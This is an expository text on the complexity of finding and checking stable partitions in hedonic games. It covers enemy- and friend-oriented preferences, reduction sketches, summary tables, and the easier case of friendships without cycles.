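Finding a stable partition can be hard even when one always exists. This is true of core stability under enemy-oriented preferences with no neutrals, where finding a partition is NP-hard. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) shows that this is still hard if every group of two or more must include one particular person.

| Preferences | Does a core stable partition exist? | Finding one | Checking a given one |
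|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy-oriented, no neutrals | always | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| Enemy-oriented, with neutrals | complete for the second level | NP-hard | coNP-complete |
| Friend-oriented, with or without neutrals | always | linear time | coNP-complete |

Checking whether a partition is core stable is hard under enemy-oriented preferences, as a simple construction shows. Suppose we want to know whether any four people in a large crowd all accept each other. We give each person in the crowd two new friends, who accept that person and each other but nobody else, and put the three of them in a group. A blocking group would need at least four people who all accept each other. The new people each accept only two others, so a blocking group would have to come from the original crowd. The partition is therefore core stable exactly when no four people in the crowd all accept each other. The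 same method works for numbers larger than four, and the question becomes hard as the number grows.

Under friend-oriented preferences, a core stable partition is easy to find by following chains of friendship. Woeginger asked whether one could also check in polynomial time whether a given partition is core stable, and marked the problem as one that "should be doable". Chen and colleagues proved that checking is coNP-complete even if all friendships are mutual, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP.

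One easy part of the task is finding a blocking group in which everyone would have more friends than they do now. We repeatedly cross out anyone who doesn't have more friends among the people left than in their current group. If anyone remains at the end, they form such a group, and otherwise none exists.

The hard part is finding blocking groups in which someone would have the same number of friends but fewer enemies. When there are no neutrals, that person will join only if the new group is smaller than their current one. The group must therefore be large enough to give others the friends they need, but small enough for this person to join.

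Chen and colleagues' proof uses this limit on size. In their game for a six-person puzzle with listed trios, six people each have one friend and 53 enemies in their current group. If two listed trios include everyone in the puzzle, there is a blocking group of 54, where these six would each have one friend and 52 enemies. A group that used three overlapping trios would need at least 60 people, so the six would refuse to join.

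Checking whether a given partition is stable is easier if its groups are small. Suppose there are 100 people and no neutrals, and no group has more than four members. Once we have ruled out blocking groups where everyone gains friends, any other blocking group has at most four members. There are about 4.1 million sets of four or fewer people, and a computer can check them one by one.

Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete under friend-oriented preferences, even without neutrals. With neutrals, deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is also NP-complete.

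### Friendships without cycles

Most of these problems become easy if the friendships contain no directed cycles, meaning that nobody can get back to themselves by going from friend to friend. This rules out mutual friendships, which are cycles of two. The condition could hold among authors who admire only those more prominent than themselves.

Without neutrals, the most prominent member of any group of two or more then has only enemies in it. The only core stable partition is therefore the one where everyone is alone, so checking is trivial. Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is also easy. In such a partition, anyone without friends must be alone. If there are any friendships, there is someone whose friends all have no friends, and that person would want to join one of them. A Nash stable partition therefore exists only if nobody has any friends.

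Stability is easier to achieve when people can also be neutral toward each other. Suppose authors are neutral toward anyone less prominent, and consider each more prominent author a friend, an enemy or a neutral. We can place them one at a time, from most to least prominent. Each author joins the existing group they like best, or starts a new one if no group is better than being alone. Authors already placed are neutral toward everyone who arrives later, so nobody has a reason to move and the resulting partition is Nash stable.

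Checking for core stability is also easy in this case, because every individually rational partition is core stable. Any blocking group would have a member with no friends in it. That person could gain only if their current group contained enemies and no friends, but then they would rather be alone, so the partition would not be individually rational. This argument fails for strict core stability because the person without friends might be indifferent and go along with the others. Checking for strict core stability remains coNP-complete.

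| Task under friend-oriented preferences | In general | Without cycles of friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Check for core stability | coNP-complete | in P |
| Check for strict core stability, no neutrals | coNP-complete | in P |
| Check for strict core stability, with neutrals | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a Nash stable partition exists, no neutrals | NP-complete | in P |
| Decide whether a Nash stable partition exists, with neutrals | NP-complete | always exists if friendships and rejections together form no cycle |
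| Decide whether an individually stable partition exists, with neutrals | NP-complete | always exists |

Even a few cycles can make these problems hard again. Without neutrals, checking for core stability is coNP-complete even if removing a single friendship would break every cycle and nobody has more than three friends. Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists stays in P if removing two friendships is enough to break every cycle, but is NP-hard if three must be removed.
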